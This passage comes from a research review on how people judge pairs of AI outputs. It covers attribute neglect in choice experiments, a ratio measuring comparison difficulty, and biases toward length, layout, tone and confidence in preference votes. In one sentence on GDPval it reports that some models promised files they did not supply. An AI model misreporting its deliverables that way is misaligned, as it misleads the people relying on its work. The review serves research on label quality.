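| 6 | not asked | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

The number of attributes predicted neglect better than time pressure, question order or personal characteristics did. But the sharpest drop, between four and five attributes, came when realistic product labels first appeared on the screen, so denser text may explain part of the drop. That would matter for research reports as well.

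The fitted curve implies that going from three to four attributes adds about 0.33 missed attributes per choice, while going from seven to eight adds only about 0.04. The curve turns down beyond eight attributes, so it can't be extended to long reports.

People also missed things that most would call important. In the choice with six attributes, 31% never looked at the safety warning. In the choices with six or eight attributes, 13% to 22% looked at neither price, but 39% to 44% never looked at the price of the conventional medicine. Many people therefore saw only one price and couldn't have compared the two. A judge who checks the citations in only one of two reports can't compare their citations either.

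Only 10 of the 32 participants missed the same number of attributes throughout. Neglect therefore seems to depend on the comparison as well as the person, so screening out careless judges would not remove it.

The number of options also affects how much people neglect attributes. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (Grebitus and Roosen, 2018) tracked eye movements in two laboratory experiments, with 109 and 117 participants, while varying the number of attributes and alternatives. Participants neglected attributes significantly more when there were more alternatives (four rather than two), and they ignored some alternatives entirely.

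Elgayar and Yegoryan (2025), in *Information Processing Patterns during Choice*, ran three more experiments and found that neglect rose with the number of attributes and fell when people cared more about the type of product. A moderate number of options seemed to make people try harder, but too many led them to ignore more. Attention to price fell less than attention to other attributes when the task became harder or people cared less about the product.

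Not every study finds neglect. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, tracked the eye movements of 10 people comparing health states on five attributes. No one completely overlooked an attribute, though participants returned slightly less often to those at the top and bottom of the list. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the other evidence that people can usually cope with about five short, familiar items.

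### Not caring and not coping

People ignore attributes for different reasons. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored attributes. Some said the attribute made no difference to them. Others wanted to simplify the choice, but their choices indicated that they hadn't ignored the attribute completely. Another group gave reasons closer to a protest against the question, and their answers revealed little about what they valued.

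The reason a judge ignores an attribute affects whether the preference label is correct. A lawyer may ignore the tone of an internal memo because tone doesn't affect the memo's usefulness. If the intended standard also gives tone no weight, the label is correct. The same lawyer may miss a contradiction between two clauses because finding it would take half an hour. That label is wrong, because the lawyer would have chosen differently after reading everything.

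In the latent-class model, an attribute's effect on a choice is its weight multiplied by 1 if the judge checks the attribute and by 0 if not. The effect of consistency is therefore zero both for a lawyer who cares about it but doesn't check it and for one who checks it but doesn't care. The two lawyers have the same chance of choosing each memo, so labels can't distinguish them.

It is also harder to tell which attributes a judge ignores from preference data than from a choice experiment. Researchers vary the attributes independently in a choice experiment, whereas a better AI output is often more accurate, longer and tidier all at once, so a judge who looks only at layout will seem to care about accuracy. Choice experiments also give each person a planned series of choices so that a model can estimate what that person ignores, but most preference datasets aren't designed this way.

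One way to separate the reasons is to compare people who should find the task easy with people who should find it hard. Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision heuristic or preference?*, did this with British health service managers, who chose between support packages for dealing with poorly performing clinicians. Of the 443 in the analysis, 330 had previously contacted the service that offered the packages. If people ignore attributes to cope, these familiar managers should have ignored fewer. A latent-class model with up to 32 groups estimated the opposite for most attributes:

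| Attribute | Ignored by familiar managers | Ignored by unfamiliar managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 37% | 12% |
| Help with facilitation | 52% | 30% |
| Behavioural assessment | 72% | 49% |
| Clinical assessment | 34% | 35% |
| Cost | 50% | 41% |
| Ignored nothing | 5% | 17% |

Heidenreich and colleagues conclude that the differences between the groups come from preferences. In earlier group discussions, some managers said that the service's advice was bureaucratic or unhelpful, or that they could handle problems themselves. The difference for advice is fairly secure, but the other estimates have wide margins of error, and the margins for the share who ignored nothing overlap between the groups. In the model, everyone who considered an attribute gave it the same weight, so some people classed as ignoring an attribute may just have cared little about it.

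The argument holds only if familiarity makes the choices easier without encouraging shortcuts. Heidenreich and colleagues accept that this may not be true of people who have developed a routine. A lawyer who has reviewed a thousand contracts may know what they can safely skip, or may have stopped reading the definitions out of habit. Experience would increase neglect in both cases, but only the second would be a problem.

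Spinks and Mortimer's evidence points more towards coping. Most participants said that all the attributes were potentially relevant to their decision, yet they missed more of them as the number of attributes grew. Alemu and colleagues found both kinds of neglect among German tourists choosing Danish fishing sites. According to Heidenreich and colleagues' account of that study, between 13% and 84% of those who ignored attributes did so because the attributes weren't important to them. That range is too wide for a collector to assume either reason without checking.

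### When removing attributes changes little

If unimportant attributes overload people, removing those attributes should improve choices about the rest. Hess tested this by giving the rail travellers six more choices that left out the attributes each person claimed to have ignored. Someone who said they had ignored wifi, for instance, saw journeys described by the other four attributes.

Hess found no systematic change. Across all the travellers, the value of an hour's travel time fell from £8.69 to £8.00, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 273 people who had ignored only wifi, none of the remaining valuations changed significantly. Other groups had a few exceptions. Among the 53 people who had ignored only ticket flexibility, the value of wifi fell from £8.19 to £2.78, though with so few people this may not mean much.

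One group's choices became noisier after the change. These 145 travellers had ignored all three extras and now saw only fare and travel time. The model's estimated score differences for them shrank to about 70% of their earlier size, enough to turn a 75–25 split into roughly 68–32. Hess suggests that they were tired, that some had never paid much attention, or that the task had become too simple to hold their interest.

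Based on these results, Hess recommends including every attribute that might matter and letting people decide what to ignore, up to the point where the task becomes a burden. For someone collecting labels, this is a reason not to cut material from AI outputs just because some judges won't use it. But the travellers had only five familiar attributes and could read each value in a moment. Hess expects that more attributes, or less familiar ones, could change the result. The experiment also removed attributes that people said they didn't use, so it provides little evidence about important attributes that people miss because checking them takes too long.

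### Predictions for long AI outputs

Choice experiments give some reason to expect that judges will ignore more attributes as outputs become more complex, and that familiar attributes they can see at a glance will still influence their judgments. These predictions also rest on the earlier argument that judges who want to save effort will skip whatever takes work to check.

Skipping attributes that are hard to check also gives the easy ones more influence. In the earlier example, layout's share of the total weight rises from 5% to 17% when the judge looks only at completeness, clarity and layout, even if the judge likes good layout no more than before.

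Each prediction needs a comparison that could prove it wrong. One option is to give one group of judges only the outputs, and a similar group the same outputs plus a verified list of the differences that matter. The second group, the informed judges, should come closer to the intended standard. Suppose one report contains a planted error. If 55% of ordinary judges and 90% of informed judges choose the other report, the ordinary judges care about the error but aren't finding it. If only 55% of informed judges choose the other report, the error probably doesn't matter much to them, and the collector may need to reconsider the standard. The list should cover every important difference, because pointing out only one flaw could make judges overweight it.

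The predictions below are inferences from choices about consumer products, health and public services, not findings about AI outputs. Studies of people comparing AI outputs can test some of them.

| Attribute | Cost of checking | Prediction | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | High. Each claim may need a source or a calculation. | Underweighted, except for errors the judge already recognises | Ordinary judges reject a report with a planted false figure as often as informed judges do |
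| Omissions | High. The judge has to know what is missing. | Underweighted, less so if the other output covers the point prominently | Removing an essential point costs a report as many wins among ordinary judges as among informed ones |
| Soundness of reasoning | High. The judge has to test each step. | Underweighted when the conclusion sounds plausible | Breaking one step, with the conclusion unchanged, affects both groups' choices equally |
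| Consistency across sections | High, and rising with length | Strongly underweighted when the conflicting passages are far apart | Judges penalise a contradiction as often across 30 pages as between neighbouring paragraphs |
| Stated uncertainty | Low to notice, high to verify | Judges respond to the amount of hedging and underweight whether the evidence justifies it | Ordinary judges favour caveats when evidence is weak and confidence when it is strong, as often as informed judges do |
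| Length | Almost none | Overweighted, in a direction that depends on the judge and task | Padding changes ordinary judges' choices no more than informed judges' choices |
| Layout | A glance | Overweighted | Swapping the two outputs' formatting changes both groups' choices equally often |
| Tone | A few paragraphs | Overweighted | Rewriting the same content in a plainer tone changes both groups' choices equally often |

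The prediction for consistency probably has the best support. To check it, a judge has to find two passages and remember the first on reaching the second, and many of the people choosing medicines failed to look at two prices even when both were on the same screen. Omissions are harder still to notice because there is no passage to look at.

The evidence for length and tone is weaker. The lawyers Yang and colleagues studied tended to choose longer documents, but the programming teachers in *Howzat?* may have rejected some hints for being too long. Nothing in these choice experiments closely corresponds to tone, so its place in the table depends on the assumption that judges rely on whatever they can assess easily.

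It is also hard to predict whether experts will neglect attributes less. Elgayar and Yegoryan found less neglect among people who were more involved with a product, while Heidenreich and colleagues found more among managers who knew the service. A specialist may notice a wrong figure without looking anything up, but still has to read to page 30 to discover that the report contradicts itself.

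## Estimating how hard a comparison will be

Collectors who know which attributes judges tend to miss still don't know which pairs judges will most often get wrong. Some comparisons are easy even when the outputs are long, and a team that could identify the hard ones beforehand could spend more on them. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, revised October 2026), the economists Shubatt and Yang propose a measure of difficulty that may help.

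Their idea is that a comparison is hard when large advantages have to be weighed against large disadvantages. In the model, a person gets a noisy impression of which option is better. The impression becomes more reliable as this ratio rises:

difficulty ratio = |V(A) − V(B)| / Σ wₖ|aₖ − bₖ|

V(A) and V(B) are the weighted totals, aₖ and bₖ are the two scores on attribute *k*, and wₖ is that attribute's weight. The top of the fraction is the better option's overall lead. The bottom adds up the sizes of the weighted differences, whichever option they favour. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a lower ratio means a harder comparison. At 0 the options are equally good, and the model predicts an even split.

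For Reports A and B in the earlier example, B's advantages of 2.05 and disadvantages of 0.70 give a ratio of 1.35/2.75, or about 0.49.

Shubatt and Yang build three properties into the measure. Similarity means that, for a given overall lead of one option over the other, the two are easier to compare if their attributes are more alike. Dominance means that the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when the better option has no disadvantages, because there is nothing to trade off. Simplification means that concentrating the differences in fewer attributes never makes the comparison harder, and often makes it easier.

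Their example uses three attributes with equal weights:

| Option | Scores | Total | Differences from y | Ratio against y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | 3, 15, 5 | 23 | | |
| x | 10, 7, 9 | 26 | +7, −8, +4 | 3/19, about 0.16 |
| x′ | 3, 14, 9 | 26 | 0, −1, +4 | 3/5, or 0.60 |

Both x and x′ are better than y by 3 points overall. But someone comparing x with y has to weigh 11 points of advantage against 8 of disadvantage, while someone comparing x′ with y has to weigh only 4 against 1.

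### The phone-plan experiment

To test the measure on options with several attributes, Shubatt and Yang recruited 493 people online to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer. Each plan had two to four charges, drawn from a monthly fee, a price per gigabyte, a device cost and a quarterly wifi fee. The instructions gave the customer's data usage, so the cheaper plan was always the right answer. Each participant had a one-in-two chance of a bonus based on how much money one of their choices saved. The study used 662 different pairs of plans, and each person made 50 choices, 10 of which repeated an earlier pair.

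In one pair, the first plan cost $17.58 a month, $2.14 per gigabyte and $179.28 a year for the device. The second cost $16.32 a month, $2.92 per gigabyte and $207.36 a year for the device. For a customer using 6 gigabytes a month, the first plan cost $84.24 less a year for data and the device but $15.12 more in monthly fees, so it was $69.12 cheaper overall. Dividing this net saving by the sum of the two differences, $99.36, gives a ratio of about 0.70.

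All four signs of difficulty fell as the ratio rose. The straight lines that Shubatt and Yang fitted to their results imply these averages:

| Difficulty ratio | Chose the dearer plan | Changed their answer on a repeat | Own estimate of being wrong | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 27% | 22% | 23% | 18.7 seconds |
| 0.49 (as for Reports A and B) | 19% | 17% | 19% | 16.1 seconds |
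| 1.00 | 6% | 7% | 13% | 11.7 seconds |

Shubatt and Yang also tested versions of the measure on lotteries and on payments at different dates. In all three kinds of choice, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

The saving at stake varied little between pairs of phone plans, and adjusting for it left all four relationships unchanged, so the hard problems weren't hard simply because the plans were close in value. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether trade-offs cause difficulty, but a weaker test of the top of the fraction, because it provides little evidence about what happens as the lead grows.

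The ratio model explained 36% of the variation in choice rates between problems. Some of the rest was chance, since each problem had only about 37 answers. Shubatt and Yang combined several models with a neural network to estimate how much of the variation any model could have predicted. By that benchmark, the ratio captured 70% of the predictable variation. A model that used only the overall lead, as Bradley-Terry does, explained 0.1%, but the lead hardly varied, so there was little it could have explained.

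The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern, because other ways of measuring the distance between two plans fitted the choices about equally well. However, some of these measures predicted more errors on certain pairs where one plan was at least as cheap on every charge than on certain pairs with trade-offs. People actually made errors on 4.5% of choices in the first group and 12.3% in the second.

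Uneven difficulty also distorts Bradley-Terry scores. If judges made errors at the phone-plan rates, the same overall lead would produce a score difference of about 1.0 at a ratio of 0.2 and 2.8 at a ratio of 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the general reason, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which noise varies between prompts. Choices reveal only the difference in quality divided by the noise, so a large but hard-to-see difference can look the same as a near-tie.

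### Estimating the ratio from a pilot

Scoring two reports on six attributes costs far more than collecting one label, so it makes sense to score a sample and use it to predict the difficulty of the rest:

1. Take perhaps 100 pairs with the same mix of requests and models as the full collection.
2. Give informed judges, who have a verified list of the important differences, time to score both outputs on each attribute.
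3. Ask them which output is better overall, and estimate the attribute weights from those choices, as in a choice experiment.
4. Calculate the ratio for each pair and look for cheap features that predict it, such as the type of request or whether both outputs came from the same model.

The last step may work only moderately well. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that disagreement predicted from an item's features correlated moderately with actual disagreement.

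The weights should come from informed judges because ordinary judges' choices give too little weight to whatever they fail to check. Judges may also have different priorities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) collects attribute comparisons separately from overall verdicts to learn whether model judges disagree about the outputs or about what matters, and a pilot with people can do the same. Suppose one judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.35, and layout 0.25 instead of 0.05. The weighted differences between Reports A and B still add up to 2.75, but A now leads by 0.25, so the ratio for this judge is only 0.09.

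The ratio also depends on which attributes the team lists. B's advantage of 1.40 on accuracy might combine a 2.00 advantage on figures with a 0.60 disadvantage on citations. If the team scores these separately, the sum of the differences rises to 3.95 and the ratio falls to 0.34, although neither report has changed. Careless scoring also lowers the ratio by creating small differences where none exist. A team should therefore use one list throughout and average several people's scores, and shouldn't compare ratios from projects with different lists.

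The pilot should also test whether the ratio predicts how hard a pair is to compare. Ordinary judges can compare the same pairs twice, a few days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. If they don't change their minds more often on low-ratio pairs, the ratio isn't measuring what makes these outputs hard to compare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

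Showing judges the same pair twice also helps separate noise from lasting differences between judges. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) does this by subtracting the rate at which judges disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of judges choose report B. Two judges picked at random will disagree 42% of the time. If judges change their answer 30% of the time when they see the pair again, the remaining 12 points come from judges who consistently favour different reports. Giving judges more time may reduce the 30 points, but it probably won't remove the 12 if the judges have different priorities.

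### Sending pairs to different kinds of judging

A low ratio can mean that the lead is small or that large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out. The team should look at the lead as well as the ratio, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar reports does little harm.

| What the pilot predicts | What to do with the pair |
| --- | --- |
| High ratio | One judge with the normal time |
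| Low ratio, small differences throughout | Allow a tie, or leave the pair out |
| Low ratio, large differences in both directions | Allow more time, or have judges assess attributes separately before choosing |
| Low ratio, and judges often change their own answers | Add judges |
| Judges are consistent but disagree with each other | Decide whose standard applies before buying more labels |

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptive methods for choosing comparisons worked better than random sampling when human effort was limited. But methods for choosing which pairs to label usually use only the lead. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, treats pairs with a small difference in reward as the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to ask about. A method that uses only the lead would treat x against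 y and x′ against y as equally hard.

The phone-plan error rates can be used to estimate roughly how much extra judges improve accuracy. If judges err independently, a majority vote of three is about 90% accurate on a pair with a ratio of 0.49. At a ratio of 0.2, seven judges are needed for the same accuracy. Judges of long reports may have quite different error rates, so the team should use rates from its own pilot.

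Adding one or two experts may not settle a hard pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of AI outputs in which two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so about half the dataset has no expert majority.

Some teams will want a cheaper signal than attribute scores. Response time looks promising after the phone-plan results, but it did poorly on MultiPref. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) gave reward models extra information about how strong each preference was. Agreement among the four people who labelled each pair raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over standard Bradley-Terry training. Judges' own statements of preference strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response time didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times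 were hard to interpret because judges also had to answer extra questions about each pair. Agreement is a better signal than response time, but teams have to pay for several labels per pair to use it.

Measuring disagreement among AI models is a cheaper way to estimate how hard a comparison will be. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Models from the same company gave more similar answers, so a team should use models from several companies. The task used fixed categories, so the result may not apply to long reports, where models could agree because they all missed the same error.

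### Where the ratio can mislead

Shubatt and Yang's model treats the difficulty of a comparison as fixed and doesn't cover the decision to look for more information. Their participants could see every charge on the screen, but judges of long outputs make that decision constantly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read AI responses while comparing them, found that judges often didn't finish the response they rejected.

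The ratio can therefore be badly wrong when a difference is large but hidden. If two reports differ only in one false revenue figure, the ratio is 1 and the model predicts an easy choice, even for judges who never check the figure.

The model also predicts that errors in comparing two options are unbiased, meaning that people choose the better option more than half the time, however hard the comparison is. With a third option present, it predicts systematic errors, including decoy effects. The two-option prediction leaves out the shortcuts that judges share, which limit how much a larger panel can help.

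The phone-plan data hint that some people use one such shortcut, counting the attributes on which each option is better. In 99 tests, Shubatt and Yang compared a problem with a version that combined the differences in two charges into one while keeping both plans' total costs the same. The ratio stayed the same, so people should have done equally well on both versions. On average, they chose the better plan less often when its two advantages became one, and more often when its two disadvantages became one. Only one of the 99 tests was statistically significant on its own.

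A team can look for shared errors by calculating the ratio twice, once with every attribute and once with only those that judges can assess quickly. If the two calculations favour different outputs, ordinary judges may quickly and confidently agree on the wrong answer. With all six attributes, B leads A with a ratio of 0.49. For a judge who considers only completeness, clarity and layout, A is better on all three and the ratio is 1. Judged by signals such as agreement and response time, this pair would look easy, but judges need enough time to check accuracy.

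## Errors found when people compare AI outputs

The predictions about length, layout and tone are the easiest to test, because software can measure all three and public voting sites supply many comparisons. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes. There is no time limit and no correct answer to check the vote against. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores calculated from the votes.

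### Length, layout and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators tried to separate style from substance. They added extra terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the chance of A winning depends on the two models' scores and also on how the answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text. They measured each difference relative to the total. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) therefore count as almost equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The fitted weights show how much each feature goes with winning:

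| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit advantage in length, on the rescaled measure, would raise the longer answer's win rate from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists would raise the win rate of the answer with more lists to just under 51%. Layout looks more important when the analysis leaves out length, because longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found a similar overlap on the French voting site Compar:IA, where it estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together.

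The adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Those models are old, but LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style weights stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

Win rates can differ widely when answers differ a lot in length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat app that sometimes offers users two answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer richer formatting and, more surprisingly, the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thinking. That would be a bias, since a delay adds nothing to the text, but slow answers may also have been better in ways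 the analysis didn't measure.

In 2025, Arena extended its style analysis to tone by having a model sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every class except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy it.

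All these figures come from votes on answers that nobody varied on purpose. The formulas adjust for which model wrote an answer, but a model may write more when it has more information to give.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) deliberately varied the tone of outputs from 2023 models. They used hidden instructions to tell a model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if it did. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, all much shorter than a research report. One group of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of several kinds of error each output contained. The three researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each kind themselves to provide a reference answer.

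| Instruction | Crowd workers' rate of factual errors, compared with the researchers' |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious | 5.3 points too low |
| No instruction on tone | 16.2 points too low |
| Authoritative | 22.3 points too low |

Besides changing the tone, the instruction tended to make the cautious outputs shorter, with fewer factual claims. It also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though the table excludes refusals. Even so, the crowd workers wrongly reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

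This is the best evidence here that a surface attribute hides a deeper one. Perceived assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68), but we can't tell from the correlation which influenced the other. A judge may trust a confident answer, or may call an answer confident because it seems good.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that a higher citation count had a strongly negative effect on human judges' choices. The four model judges in the study didn't show this effect. Three of them favoured longer responses, by 5.9 to 11.2 percentage points.

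The same paper also compared a response with altered citations to the intact version, which comes close to changing only one attribute. In three of the conditions, every model judge favored the altered response less, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. This doesn't establish whether the models checked that the citations were valid, and it isn't evidence about people. The same altered responses would make a good test for human judges.

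### Accuracy, omissions and safety

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall ratings of 900 outputs, using error reports from one group of crowd workers and ratings from another. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered them much less, even though crowd workers could find these errors when asked to look. So the people giving overall ratings either hadn't looked for them or didn't mind them much.

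Asking people directly about accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an output that the model had written for a different request. The workers rated it below the other output more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked these outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the request, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people's overall impression of an output affects their answers about particular errors.

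In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and model judges to rate answers with deliberately planted flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A reader can see that an answer is short before reading it, and can spot bad grammar within a sentence or two. The result roughly fits the argument that judges are more likely to miss errors that take more effort to check, though some may sincerely prefer a full answer with one mistake to a correct answer that is too brief to use.

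Professionals with more time may do better. The experts in *GDPval* spent more than an hour on the average comparison, without knowing who or what had produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations of their choices. For three of the four models analysed, the most common reason for losing to the human professional was failing to follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files but didn't supply them, or ignored the reference data.

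This counts against a simple version of the prediction about omissions. An expert can notice that a requested spreadsheet is missing by checking the output against the request, but it is much harder to notice that a new regulation is missing from a market report if the client didn't ask about it. The experts' stated reasons can't show how often they missed such omissions, because no one can cite an omission they didn't notice.

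Layout also mattered to the experts. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors, but it lost mainly because of formatting. Claude Opus 4.1, whose strength was document formatting and slide layout, did better overall. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting may not explain all of that gain, since the new instructions also asked for checks on correctness. It also seems wrong to call the whole gain bias, because a client can't use a slide with half its text cut off.

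Researchers can also look for neglected attributes by comparing what people say they value with what they choose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries and then had them talk to 21 models. The whole task took 70 minutes on average. In the survey, people rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 on average, with far more disagreement.

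In each conversation, participants scored up to four answers to their opening prompt, with no reference answer. They then rated how well their favourite did on each attribute and how much that attribute influenced their choice. The models were told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't sway participants.

The importance people gave an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The data are not enough to show that people don't act on their stated values. Kirk and colleagues point out that the topic, the models or the task design could explain the gap. Almost everyone also rated factuality near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with their later reasons. The reasons are also self-reports, so a person who chose an answer "because it was factual" may never have checked a fact.

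What the result does count against is using a survey of what judges value to set the attribute weights for a real comparison.

For most attributes, people who thought their favourite answer had performed well on the attribute also tended to give it as a reason for their choice, but for safety the two ratings weren't strongly related. This could happen without any error by the raters, because if all four answers are safe, safety can't help anyone choose between them. But people collecting labels to teach a model about safety can't rely on ordinary conversations, because safety may rarely decide which answer people choose.

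### How often experts agree

Experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate cases that had all been labeled as losses for GPT-5 against the human professional. In about 23% of the new ratings, the experts judged the model's work to be better. In about 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

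Agreement is lower still on outputs whose worth is hard to establish. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score research proposals written by a model. The human-written proposals used as a starting point were about 700 words long. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Pairs of researchers then had an hour, or four more minutes per proposal, to discuss the same 15 and revise their scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that ten minutes per proposal isn't enough to form a considered opinion, which seems fair.

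Baig and colleagues turned the scores into preferences and checked them against two researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so only the strongly confident judgments made after discussion stand out. Discussion didn't help in general, though the groups are small (65 comparisons for the 68% figure). Agreement rose further, to 83%, when one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on the five-point scale, but very few pairs from the same prompt had a gap that large.

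The published benchmark keeps 92 pairs that meet both conditions, strong confidence after discussion and a gap of at least two points. The much-quoted 77% for human experts applies only to these pairs. Each pair's "correct" answer is one confident researcher's preference, and 77% is how often other researchers' scores favored the same proposal. It doesn't measure how often experts are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

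Agreement on fiction can also be close to chance. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology, trained for the task, compared 60 pairs of short stories over a week. Their agreement was 0.070 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's quality checks suggest that the students read properly but had different tastes. One preferred the "reasoning" models' stories 80% of the time and another 36.7%. A panel of model judges, tuned to match earlier human ratings of stories, was more consistent but did not match the students. It chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 55.2% of the students' votes.

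An agreement rate therefore says little about accuracy until we know how the errors are spread. Suppose that judges compare 100 pairs with a clear better output in each, choose independently, and can't declare a tie. All three of these panels would agree 71% of the time:

| Panel | Accuracy of one judge | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each judge has an 82% chance of being right on every pair | 82% | 100% |
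| Everyone is right on 42 pairs and guesses on 58 | 71% | 71% |
| Everyone is right on 30 pairs, wrong on 12 and guesses on 58 | 59% | 59% |

In the last panel, a visible flaw or a confident tone might mislead everybody on the same 12 pairs.

Low agreement can mislead in the other direction, by making judges seem less accurate than they are. If two judges agree only 53% of the time, each could still have a 62% chance of being right on every pair, and a majority of 25 such judges would be right about 90% of the time. But they could also all be guessing. Telling these cases apart requires some pairs with trustworthy reference answers, and neither *GDPval* nor *TASTE* has reference answers that are independent of this kind of judgment.

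### Labels that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels don't express a preference at all. They draw on survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question at different times. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a small change in wording can change the answer. Preference feedback also forces an answer, and a reward model learns from that answer whether or not it reflects a real preference.

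To test for this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for judges who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In the PRISM data, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical:

| Their explanation | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No real preference | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
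| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases in the table were included because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, and the researchers decided on the explanations themselves. The 57% figure therefore doesn't mean that 57% of all labels are empty. Slider ratings are also prone to this kind of variation. Nobody has a fixed idea of what a greeting deserves out of 100, but the same person might reliably prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences.

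Their stronger evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One judge gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The less consistent judges gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these judges shouldn't push the ratings in one direction.

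A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the link between consistency and harsh ratings may come from the scale itself. A consistent judge can also be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still an open question whether filtering judges this way leads to better reward models.

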